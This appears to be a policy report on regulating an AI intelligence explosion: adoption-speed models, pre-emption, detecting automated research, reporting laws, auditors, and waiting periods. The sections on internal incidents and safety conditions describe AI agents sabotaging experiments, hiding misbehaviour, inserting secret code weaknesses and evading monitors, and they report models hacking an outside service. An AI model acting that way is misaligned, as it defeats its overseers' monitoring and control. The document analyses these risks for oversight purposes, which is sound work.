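The best policy is to let the sectors with the least potential for harm adopt first and to open up the rest as the estimated chance of disaster falls. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of a disaster that would take 20 years to appear on average. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the new technology can't abandon it. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

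A more powerful technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage grows with its power. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Private firms would adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this, but the regulator would need very detailed information to set it. A simpler policy would bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date.

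The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the true values of the parameters. The model also implies, less comfortably for anyone who expects transformative AI soon, that society would learn very little from a short pause unless researchers used it to learn faster than they would by just waiting. With their numbers, two uneventful years lower the believed probability of a disaster only from 20% to 18.4%, and twenty years lower it to 8.4%.

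Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge arrives at the same rate however widely people use the technology. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had made a similar assumption about land. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. If regulators discover harms by watching AI in use, faster adoption can be better because they find problems sooner, especially if people can reverse the adoption. This is a good argument for trying out a tutoring program in schools, but a much weaker one for adopting a system that could help its users make a virus, because the first clear evidence of harm might be an epidemic.

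In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. They show that a regulator facing a better-informed company can protect itself by capping how far the company may scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. If the company learns something alarming and goes more slowly than the cap allows, society benefits from its caution. Among the policies with the best worst-case result, this is the only one that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. This gives binding limits some theoretical support even where regulators know less than the companies. However, the result depends on the regulator being able to observe and enforce the cap, and the model includes only one company, with no foreign rival to overtake it.

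### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock apply the logic of options to governments themselves. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well later, a strategy they call "radical optionality". It depends on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
- Its capabilities, benefits and risks, and the best way to handle them, are profoundly uncertain.
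- A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

The case for acting early depends most on the last assumption, which is in effect that preparing takes longer than the warning a government would get. A government that accepted only the other three could still wait.

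Winter and Bullock first reject "permissionless innovation", under which governments would only enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. They have some sympathy for this view, because they think excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by prolonging air pollution from other fuels. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and Winter and Bullock expect AI to have military uses that may prove as important. They think people who want no new rules usually assume, without saying so, that AI will never become that powerful. A government that did nothing until it was alarmed might then regulate harshly and incompetently, which would hurt AI companies too.

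Winter and Bullock also criticize the precautionary principle. Its strict form forbids any risky activity until someone proves it safe, which ignores the harm the prohibition might do. A more careful version holds that even a small chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. They call this version sound in theory, but reply that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that research would continue in authoritarian states if democracies stopped. They prefer the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That record is only limited reassurance about AI, because it comes from technologies whose failures people survived and could correct.

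They oppose detailed rules based on predictions of what AI will become, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology and their first rules tend to be hard to change. They would start instead with measures that cost companies little, such as reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, model testing, better security and hiring experts.

Winter and Bullock expect four objections. The first is that regulators given new tools will look for reasons to use them. They answer that their proposals mostly provide information and staff, and that elected officials can supervise how agencies use them. The second is that flexible rule-making is undemocratic, since an agency can move faster by skipping public consultation. Winter and Bullock accept that flexibility and democratic input conflict, but think an unprepared government is more likely to resort to something worse, such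 as a crash programme to build AI under state control. The third is that a government could turn its new capacity against its citizens. Because they take this risk seriously, they leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals, and they argue that skill in testing models gives officials little new power to abuse. The fourth is that private regulators could do the job. Winter and Bullock reply that even the leading proposals for private regulation need a competent public office to license the regulators, and that an industry body can't force a company to comply.

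These replies work best for the modest measures on the list. An agency that reads companies' safety reports can do little harm. The hammer objection becomes stronger with each power an agency has to stop companies from doing something, and a government would need those powers in an emergency.

### Is almost any spending justified?

The "radical" part of the strategy is that Winter and Bullock want governments to spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital on preparing. Even if a measure had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, they argue, the other 5% would justify it a thousand times over.

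A measure with a 5% chance of success breaks even if success is worth 20 times what the measure costs. To repay its cost a thousand times over, success would have to be worth 20,000 times as much. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill that would give $300 million over three years to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates AI models. At the same 5% chance, that spending would break even if success were worth $6 billion, which is the value of lowering the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points. A good testing office could plausibly do that, so the argument for acting early holds at this scale.

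This argument doesn't hold at every scale. A programme costing $100 billion, with the same 5% chance of working, would have to lower the probability of the same catastrophe by 20 percentage points to break even. Assuming a larger catastrophe would lower that threshold, but the conclusion would then depend almost entirely on a guess about the stakes. Winter and Bullock are wary of this kind of reasoning when supporters of precaution use it, because the potential benefits of AI are enormous too. Their own argument also leaves out the chance that a measure does harm, which matters because a 5% chance of harm would cancel out a 5% chance of an equally large benefit.

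Political capital is also scarcer than money. By one count, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so political capital used on one AI measure is not available for another. An argument that justifies nearly every measure doesn't help a government choose among them, but it does show that today's testing offices have very small budgets compared with what is at stake.

### Early rules that aged badly

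Two American examples support the case against detailed early rules. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to address the problems of home taping early, but personal computers then changed how people copied music, and the law was mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Winter and Bullock contrast the Act with the government's hands-off approach to the early internet, which they think has held up better.

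The other example is SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. If the bill had become law, California would have needed a new statute to change the threshold. An earlier draft had used a definition that a regulator could update, but legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure start-ups that the law wouldn't affect them.

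This example is less damning than it looks. The $6 million covers one training run and excludes the research that led up to it. The threshold would have missed some cheap and capable models, but it would probably still have covered the biggest American developers, where an intelligence explosion is most likely to begin. Two failures are also too few to show how often early rules fail, and the safety records of aviation and nuclear power show that regulators can control a complex technology without fully understanding its risks. Both examples do show the danger of writing a technical detail into a statute. The European Union's AI Act is more flexible because officials can amend its annexes and procedures, but its core definitions are fixed. One of them ties the rules for the most powerful general-purpose AI to individual models instead of the companies that make them. As a result, it is often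 unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has created a new one and taken on separate legal duties for it.

### Closing off the states

A decision not to regulate can be just as hard to reverse. In 2025, a budget bill in Congress originally would have barred states from enforcing their laws regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The final version of the ban would have lasted five years, exempted some general laws, and applied only to states that accepted certain federal broadband funds.

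Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, is not unusual. Winter and Bullock expect Congress to pre-empt some state AI laws eventually, and they prefer uniform national rules to a patchwork. They object to the 2025 proposal because it would have removed the states' rules without replacing them. In the past, Congress overrode state rules on a new technology only after deciding on a national approach. Because Congress passes so few laws, national rules could have taken years to follow.

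Supporters of pre-emption also argue from timing. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom says in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that replacing state laws with a single standard gets harder as more states pass different ones. This is the Collingridge dilemma applied to regulation, because state rules, like technologies, can become entrenched. But Congress can still override entrenched state rules with a single law, whereas a state forbidden to legislate can't make up for years of missing rules if an intelligence explosion begins in the meantime.

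The dispute has continued. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws it considered onerous. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to ban all state regulation of AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The bipartisan draft bill followed in June. It would stop states from regulating how companies build AI, though they could still regulate how people use it. In exchange, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and let independent auditors check them every six months. The limits on states and the developers' federal duties would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

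This is much closer to what Winter and Bullock recommend, because national rules would replace the state rules and the arrangement would have an end date. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an AI safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also take away the states' power over development, the stage at which an intelligence explosion would begin. Although three years is short for a law, it could be long compared with the warning time. In November 2026, the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress and raised their number of governorships to 30. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may now move faster than Congress.

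### Should governments write binding rules now?

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball opposes government safety and security standards for frontier AI developers at this point. He takes seriously the possibility that automated research will produce superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years, but he doubts that officials could design good standards and thinks theirs would probably make current practice worse. He also expects better AI to change which standards are possible and desirable. So that the public doesn't have to trust the companies blindly, he would have independent auditors check whether developers follow their own safety plans.

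Anton Leicht argues in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that most specific proposals made today for governing superintelligence will miss the point. He expects human-level AI to spread through the economy some years before superintelligence arrives. Until that happens, he thinks, people won't know enough to write sensible rules for superintelligence, and politicians won't take such rules seriously. He would rather protect the political system from the shocks that come first, such as mass unemployment and conflict between countries with and without access to AI, so that it can still make good decisions when the time comes.

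Leicht acknowledges that his argument may not apply in a rapid intelligence explosion. His advice to wait assumes several years of warning. In the worked example based on Chan and colleagues' estimates, research speeds up tenfold within 17 months of full automation. A legislature that began drafting a law at full automation might still be holding hearings by then. Ball's position has a similar weakness. Better AI may well help officials write better standards, but they would still need time to pass and enforce them.

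One argument for adopting binding rules now is that few exist. Ball himself pointed out in early 2026 that the United States had no security rules for frontier developers and no testing requirements for AI systems built by other AI systems. Developers bear only part of the damage they might cause, so they have too little reason to be careful. They are also likely to become harder to regulate as more of the economy depends on them. Bullock (2026) concedes that people can reasonably ask for strict rules now if they are confident that the rules would do more good than harm. Some are already asking for them, in *How to Pace the US Frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation by the AI Futures Project, and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. Both appeared in the late summer of 2026, according to the references in *Safety Research and the Allocation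 of Frontier Compute* (2026).

The disagreement is smaller for some rules than for others. A duty to protect model weights from theft is a good candidate for early action because the danger is familiar, the protections take a long time to put in place, and the rule would do limited harm if transformative AI never came. Detailed standards for how a superintelligent system must behave are a poor candidate, because nobody yet knows what such a system would be like. Rules such as a limit on automated research fall in between, since they would be very harmful if imposed too soon and useless if imposed too late. Legislatures could pass these now as if-then commitments, with an expiry date and definitions that a regulator can update, but they would have to say what evidence should bring the rules into force. Winter and Bullock leave that open, writing only that governments should regulate when the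 need becomes clear. A well-prepared government that never decided what evidence to act on could still act too late.

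## How would a government know that an explosion was starting?

A law that takes effect when an intelligence explosion begins is useful only if someone can tell that one has begun. Most of the evidence will be inside a few companies, because developers use their best models for their own research before releasing them, if they release them at all. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors examine a released model even if the company discloses little about it. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, gets no such scrutiny, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Internal models can also be riskier than released ones, because staff often use versions that comply with any request, and a research agent may be able to change the company's code or launch training runs.

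Anthropic's progress in 2026 shows how much outsiders can miss. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the evidence came from unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

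Outsiders can look for clues in benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and the price of computing power, as the writer Benjamin Todd did in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The price of computing power should rise if better algorithms make each chip more useful. But all three measures can change for other reasons. A high score may come from one unusually large training run, and revenue may jump because one company is catching up with another. Tests can also become too easy to measure further progress. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

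*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Almost all the evidence comes from what companies choose to publish. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026), found that nobody systematically reports how much research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements began as an AI's idea. No AI system that a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. A government would need the missing figures to know when that was about to change.

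### How much of the research AI does

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators, drawn from experiments, staff surveys, records of daily work and company accounts. The share of research done by AI is the most obvious indicator and among the hardest to define. If AI takes over a researcher's old tasks, the researcher will find new ones, so the share of current work done by AI can stay flat while the company gets far more done. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the measure relatively useless for this reason.

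Anthropic's automation index partly addresses the problem. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that the company sampled 20% of its research activity each week in July 2026 and compared the tasks with a set from January. It found no increase in entirely new kinds of work done by people. That is reassuring about those six months, but the company would have to keep making the comparison as the work changed. Companies also have no common method for measuring automation. The month Anthropic published its index, OpenAI reported the number of agent workdays per human workday. Neither figure can be converted into the other, so a government could not use them to tell which company had automated more.

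Simpler measures, such as the share of code that AI writes or how much it speeds up programming, can be very misleading. Anthropic's AI systems write most of its code, but METR suggests that AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job. AI may also speed up some low-stakes programming more than 20-fold, but with the resulting code worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

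Surveys have a similar weakness. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether its model could automate research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) considered this weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. In the autumn, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the company's overall pace had roughly doubled. Both could be true, since research also depends on compute, but a government that relied on the survey would get a very different impression of the company's pace.

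Records of how work is divided between researchers and AI are harder to collect but more informative. Software could track how much time researchers spend writing code and how much they spend checking AI's work. Companies could also list what their AI systems may do without approval, such as starting a training run. These lists would describe only formal rules, though, so they would overstate human oversight if the person responsible approved every request without reading it.

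### How the money is spent

As AI replaces research staff, a growing part of the budget should go to compute. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest tracking this as the capital share:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

Suppose a company spends $2 billion on staff, $6 billion on compute for experiments and $2 billion on compute for running AI researchers. Its capital share is 80%. Spending another $4 billion on AI researchers would raise the share to 86%, but so would spending it on larger experiments, with no additional automation. A government therefore needs to know all three amounts separately. Chan, Winter and colleagues want companies to report this split because it is also needed to estimate r, the returns to research effort. The split could help show whether a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back an explosion.

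Anthropic published a different split in September 2026. In one week in July, about 6% of its compute for AI research went to safety work, according to Mint. The share was about 12% for research driven by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company considers these estimates conservative and that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. The figures help to judge a company's priorities, but they cannot show whether AI labour is replacing human labour.

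### The rate of progress

The most direct sign of an explosion would be faster progress. A government could measure this by tracking how much compute a company needs each year to reach the same test score. If the company needs half as much as it did last year, its efficiency has doubled.

Efficiency can rise for reasons unrelated to automated research. Some improvements help large models more than small ones. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison involving transformers, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over an older design grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as training compute rose 30-fold. A company could therefore appear to be making discoveries faster when it was only training bigger models. Efficiency can also rise without any improvement in the best performance. For example, the cost of scoring 50% on a test could keep falling while the best score stayed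 at 75%.

METR tried to separate the causes of faster AI progress at Anthropic. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved on a combined index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the current acceleration. Overall, METR was less certain than the interval suggests. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as new information came in.

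It took about a year for an outside body to establish that the pace had doubled, and the assessment itself took 11 weeks. A doubling is not yet an intelligence explosion, but in the worked example based on Chan, Winter and colleagues' estimates, research doubles in speed about nine and a half months after full automation and reaches ten times its original speed about seven and a half months later. An 11-week investigation that began at the doubling would take up a third of those seven and a half months. Anthropic has not reached full automation, so that schedule does not apply to it today, but a government that waited for a clear trend in test scores could easily find out too late.

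### Incidents inside companies

Incidents are a separate warning sign because they show whether people are losing control of automated research, which could happen before or after progress speeds up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues want companies to record every attempt by an AI system to sabotage an experiment, hide misbehaviour or insert a secret weakness into code. The company would also note how it discovered each attempt, how severe the attempt was and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions.

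In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action before it ran. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw around 50 of them. These numbers don't measure how often agents deliberately misbehaved, because a monitor can block harmless mistakes and miss skilful deception.

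An increase in incidents could also mean that the company had more agents or better monitors. To distinguish these explanations, the company could instruct a model to sabotage test projects and measure how often the monitors caught it. If detection stayed constant in the tests while incidents per agent rose in real work, the company would have good reason to worry. But a model that chose to deceive its developer might behave differently from one instructed to.

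The agents are also a security problem. Sarma and colleagues warn that the agents have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so someone who secretly took control of one could influence how the company built future systems. Incident reports should therefore cover attacks on internal agents as well as misbehaviour by them. OpenAI has already paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

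### Would half of research labour be a good trigger?

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating the automation of half of machine-learning research labour as a sign that an intelligence explosion is beginning. Whether that threshold has been passed depends on what counts as automated. On Anthropic's index for August 2026, the automated share was more than 90%, 26% or zero, depending on which levels of its scale count as automated.

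The threshold is also a poor guide to the speed of research. Suppose AI does a share s of the original work instantly and researchers move to the remaining tasks. If nothing else limits them, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1−s). Automating half the work doubles the pace, automating 90% raises it tenfold and automating 99% raises it a hundredfold. But if one remaining task, such as choosing which research to pursue, cannot go any faster, the index could reach a high level with little effect on the pace. Automating that last task would then barely move the index but could greatly speed up progress.

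A company could also game the measure. If crossing the threshold brought restrictions, it could split tasks differently, add a token human approval or choose a stricter grader. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Companies may also want to exaggerate it to customers and investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report appeared.

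Companies' own thresholds have run into similar trouble. One of Anthropic's is crossed when two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate happen in one. OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model that helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would have in 2024. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The two organisations disagreed even though they had seen much of the same private data. A law that relied on a threshold would have to specify who decides whether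 a company has crossed it, and that should not be the company.

IFP, an American think tank, proposes setting thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated research most likely to create severe risks. AI doing half of research labour could be one of several early thresholds if it triggered only an inspection. A sudden shift of spending towards AI labour, a sharp rise in efficiency or a serious incident could also trigger an inspection. A company would find it harder to disguise all of these than just one, and a false alarm would take up some weeks of inspectors' time. Restrictions on research should depend on what the inspectors found.

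### What companies must report

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, are the main American laws on frontier developers. In the European Union, a Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Kwon and Casper compared the three as they stood in January 2026.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Act and Code |
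|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, but one key duty applies only to "extensive" use, which the law leaves undefined | The same, and only for models with a link to New York | Probably, but the boundaries are untested |
| What must developers report about it? | A confidential summary of risks every quarter | A confidential summary of risks every quarter | A high-level safety framework; detailed reports only for models placed on the market |
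| How soon must they report serious incidents? | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | The duty covers the model's whole life |

The American laws were the clearest about internal use, but their quarterly summaries contain a company's conclusions without the test results behind them. Neither law gives regulators a way to check those conclusions. Companies also decide which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. A developer could assess a model in January, retrain it a little every day and give it new tools throughout February. By March it might be far more capable, even though no single change seemed important. In the worked example, the fifth and sixth doublings of software quality together take less than three months, so both could happen between one quarterly report and the next.

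The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use". It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify for that exemption. The larger gap is that a regulator could receive a general description of safety procedures without learning what an internal model can do.

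Regulators may also need to know how powerful a system is to show that the law applies to it, but they can't demand that information until they have shown that the law applies. New York reduces this problem by making large developers register every two years, although the register lists companies, not their internal models. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy request code, data and model weights. But the bill counts a model as deployed only when it leaves the developer's custody, so the ban on deploying models without complying would not apply to a system kept inside the company.

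Later in 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues still found that reporting laws either did not adequately cover internal research or did not specify which indicators to report. A government could specify indicators without waiting for a perfect measure, because companies already know how many researchers they employ and what they spend on compute. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports the recent state laws but argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

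### Auditors and whistleblowers

An auditor can check whether a company's reports are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper with contributors from 27 organisations, calls for rigorous outside assessment of leading developers' safety and security practices. Yearly audits would suit practices that change slowly, such as security procedures. But yearly audits, and even the six-monthly audits in the draft bill before Congress, would be a poor way to detect an intelligence explosion.

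Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest placing auditors inside some companies permanently, or requiring outside tests before a company uses a new model internally. They draw on the examples of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors work at American nuclear plants and can see monitoring data in real time, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. An inspector at an AI company could watch AI agents' records, compute use and unreleased test scores as they changed. The comparison with nuclear power has limits, because a reactor has a stable design and known failure modes, whereas an inspector at an AI company would be looking for problems that nobody had seen before.

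Anthropic has said it will embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. It expects them to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor indicators. This would be a large improvement on quarterly summaries, but a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation when the findings become inconvenient. A legal right of entry would be more dependable, especially if it also covered companies that had not invited evaluators.

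Employees can report what inspectors miss. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for concerns and to give monthly updates on their investigations, but its protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that research had suddenly become five times faster might not qualify, and a faster pace might not count as an incident. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protections. Extending protection to anyone who reports a crossed threshold or a false indicator would cost little, but legislators would have to act while companies still employed enough people to notice.

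### Secrets, burdens and captured auditors

METR's assessment is the best available test of what deep access can achieve and what its drawbacks are. Anthropic provided internal benchmark scores, compute figures, records of agents' use and about 15 interviews with key staff, but in a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

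That is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, since a report that helped competitors speed up would worsen the danger it described. It is a much weaker argument against showing the evidence to a government office that can keep secrets. Officials could read the full version while the public saw the conclusions and industry-wide totals. The office would need strong security, because a collection of several companies' research secrets would be an attractive target for spies.

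Some indicators would burden companies much more than others. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate the capital share as highly feasible to measure, because companies already keep accounts of research spending. Detecting sabotage by AI systems or tracing defects in their work could require substantial engineering, and software that monitors researchers' screens would raise privacy concerns. A government could start by requiring companies to report accounts, headcount and incidents they already know about, and limit more demanding requirements to the few developers at the frontier.

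Auditors may also become too close to the companies they inspect. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access and free use of their models. It still criticised Anthropic's public risk report, but an evaluator that needs an invitation for its next assessment always has some reason to be lenient. Governments could weaken that incentive by choosing and paying the auditors themselves and by regularly rotating them between companies. They would still have to compete for people who understand frontier research, many of whom work for the developers or hope to.

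## How could the pace of AI development be limited?

Knowing that AI progress is accelerating helps only if someone can then slow it down. A government would need a measure of progress that shows when a limit applies, a legal power to impose the limit, a way to stop a company that ignores it, and a rule for lifting it. Without these, a slowdown depends on trust, and all of them take time to set up.

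For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November 2026 that the company would start pretraining its next model in January, at least six weeks late, to improve its security and the model's alignment. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But a critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The delay is probably real, since Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But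 a competitor deciding whether to slow down too would want better evidence.

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so AI companies can't simply agree to slow down. Amodei wrote in September that the US government would first have to grant an antitrust exemption, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The government could prepare this exemption now and limit it to safety standards and the pace of development, so that companies couldn't use it to fix prices.

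### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky argued for if-then commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, building on policies that a few AI companies had adopted the year before. One of his examples was a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A company that found its model could do this would have to delay release or further development until it had made sure that users couldn't easily get such help. People who disagreed about how soon such a model would arrive could still agree on the rule.

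Anthropic has since loosened its commitments, according to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin says the third version of the company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped its promises to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He also objects to a second, weaker framework that Anthropic wrote for legal compliance, which has no binding rules on internal deployment. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. But outsiders can't observe such a change of belief inside the company, whereas a test could detect Karnofsky's trigger.

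Competition makes such promises hard to keep. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. The pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether other developers followed comparable standards. A company that makes such a promise alone falls behind its competitors whenever the condition is met. A law that applied the same condition to every frontier developer would remove that disadvantage, at least within one country.

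### Safety conditions for continued development

A law could also require companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before they continue development, instead of requiring them to stop after a warning. Chan and colleagues suggest allowing development to continue only with measures such as robust monitoring of automated research. They also suggest that companies run some research systems on networks with no outside connection, which would make it harder for a system to escape or for someone to steal its weights.

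Amodei now supports conditions of this kind. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he wants companies to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. Officials could halt training or use if a model reached a certain level of capability without matching safety and security.

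Mowshowitz broadly supports these proposals in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but he expects that a company acting in bad faith could easily game a risk report. He also says the evaluators working inside AI companies are not getting the full employee-like access that the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

Deciding what counts as adequate is also hard. Nobody knows how to prove that a model far more capable than its testers is safe, so a law that demanded proof would amount to a ban, while one that accepted a written plan would change very little. The most useful conditions are ones that a company can visibly fail, such as a minimum detection rate for its monitors in sabotage tests.

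### Waiting periods and caps on progress

A cap on capability gains would limit the speed of progress directly, regardless of how safe a company believed its models were. Chan and colleagues list a cap as an option but don't say how to set it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak's plan to keep humans in control requires a cap. In his plan, aligned AI systems and monitoring stay ahead of misaligned systems. According to Mowshowitz, Barak does not know a good way to set or implement the cap.

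A waiting period is a simpler way to get a similar effect. Amodei wants the law to make frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. Human researchers would study the new model in the meantime, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version, during which it still uses the new model for safety and security research.

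A fixed wait slows fast progress much more than slow progress. In the worked example based on Chan and colleagues' estimates, research eventually runs ten times as fast as it did at the start. With a 90-day wait, developers would have to use three-month-old models. When software reached the level that would otherwise bring the tenfold speed-up, it would be doubling about every two months instead of every two weeks. The newest models could then supply an AI workforce about 2.8 times as large as the three-month-old ones could. With λ at 1.40, using the older models would cut research output by a factor of 2.8^1.4, or about four, so research would run roughly 2.5 times as fast as at the start. With a 14-day wait, it would run about six times as fast.

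These figures hold only if every improvement triggers a waiting period. Small, frequent updates could avoid one, just as they can avoid quarterly reports. A regulator could prevent this by measuring the total gain since the last model that completed a waiting period. It would also have to separate safety research from capability research, which is difficult because some work serves both purposes. Tech Trenches points out that in Anthropic's trial, the company makes this distinction itself.

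### Limits based on perplexity

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and human capabilities grew. Such limits need a unit of measurement, and Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, used alongside other tests.

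Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts four words in turn and assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to the words that actually appear. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, 1.04, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^1.04, or 2.83, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely words. A better model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

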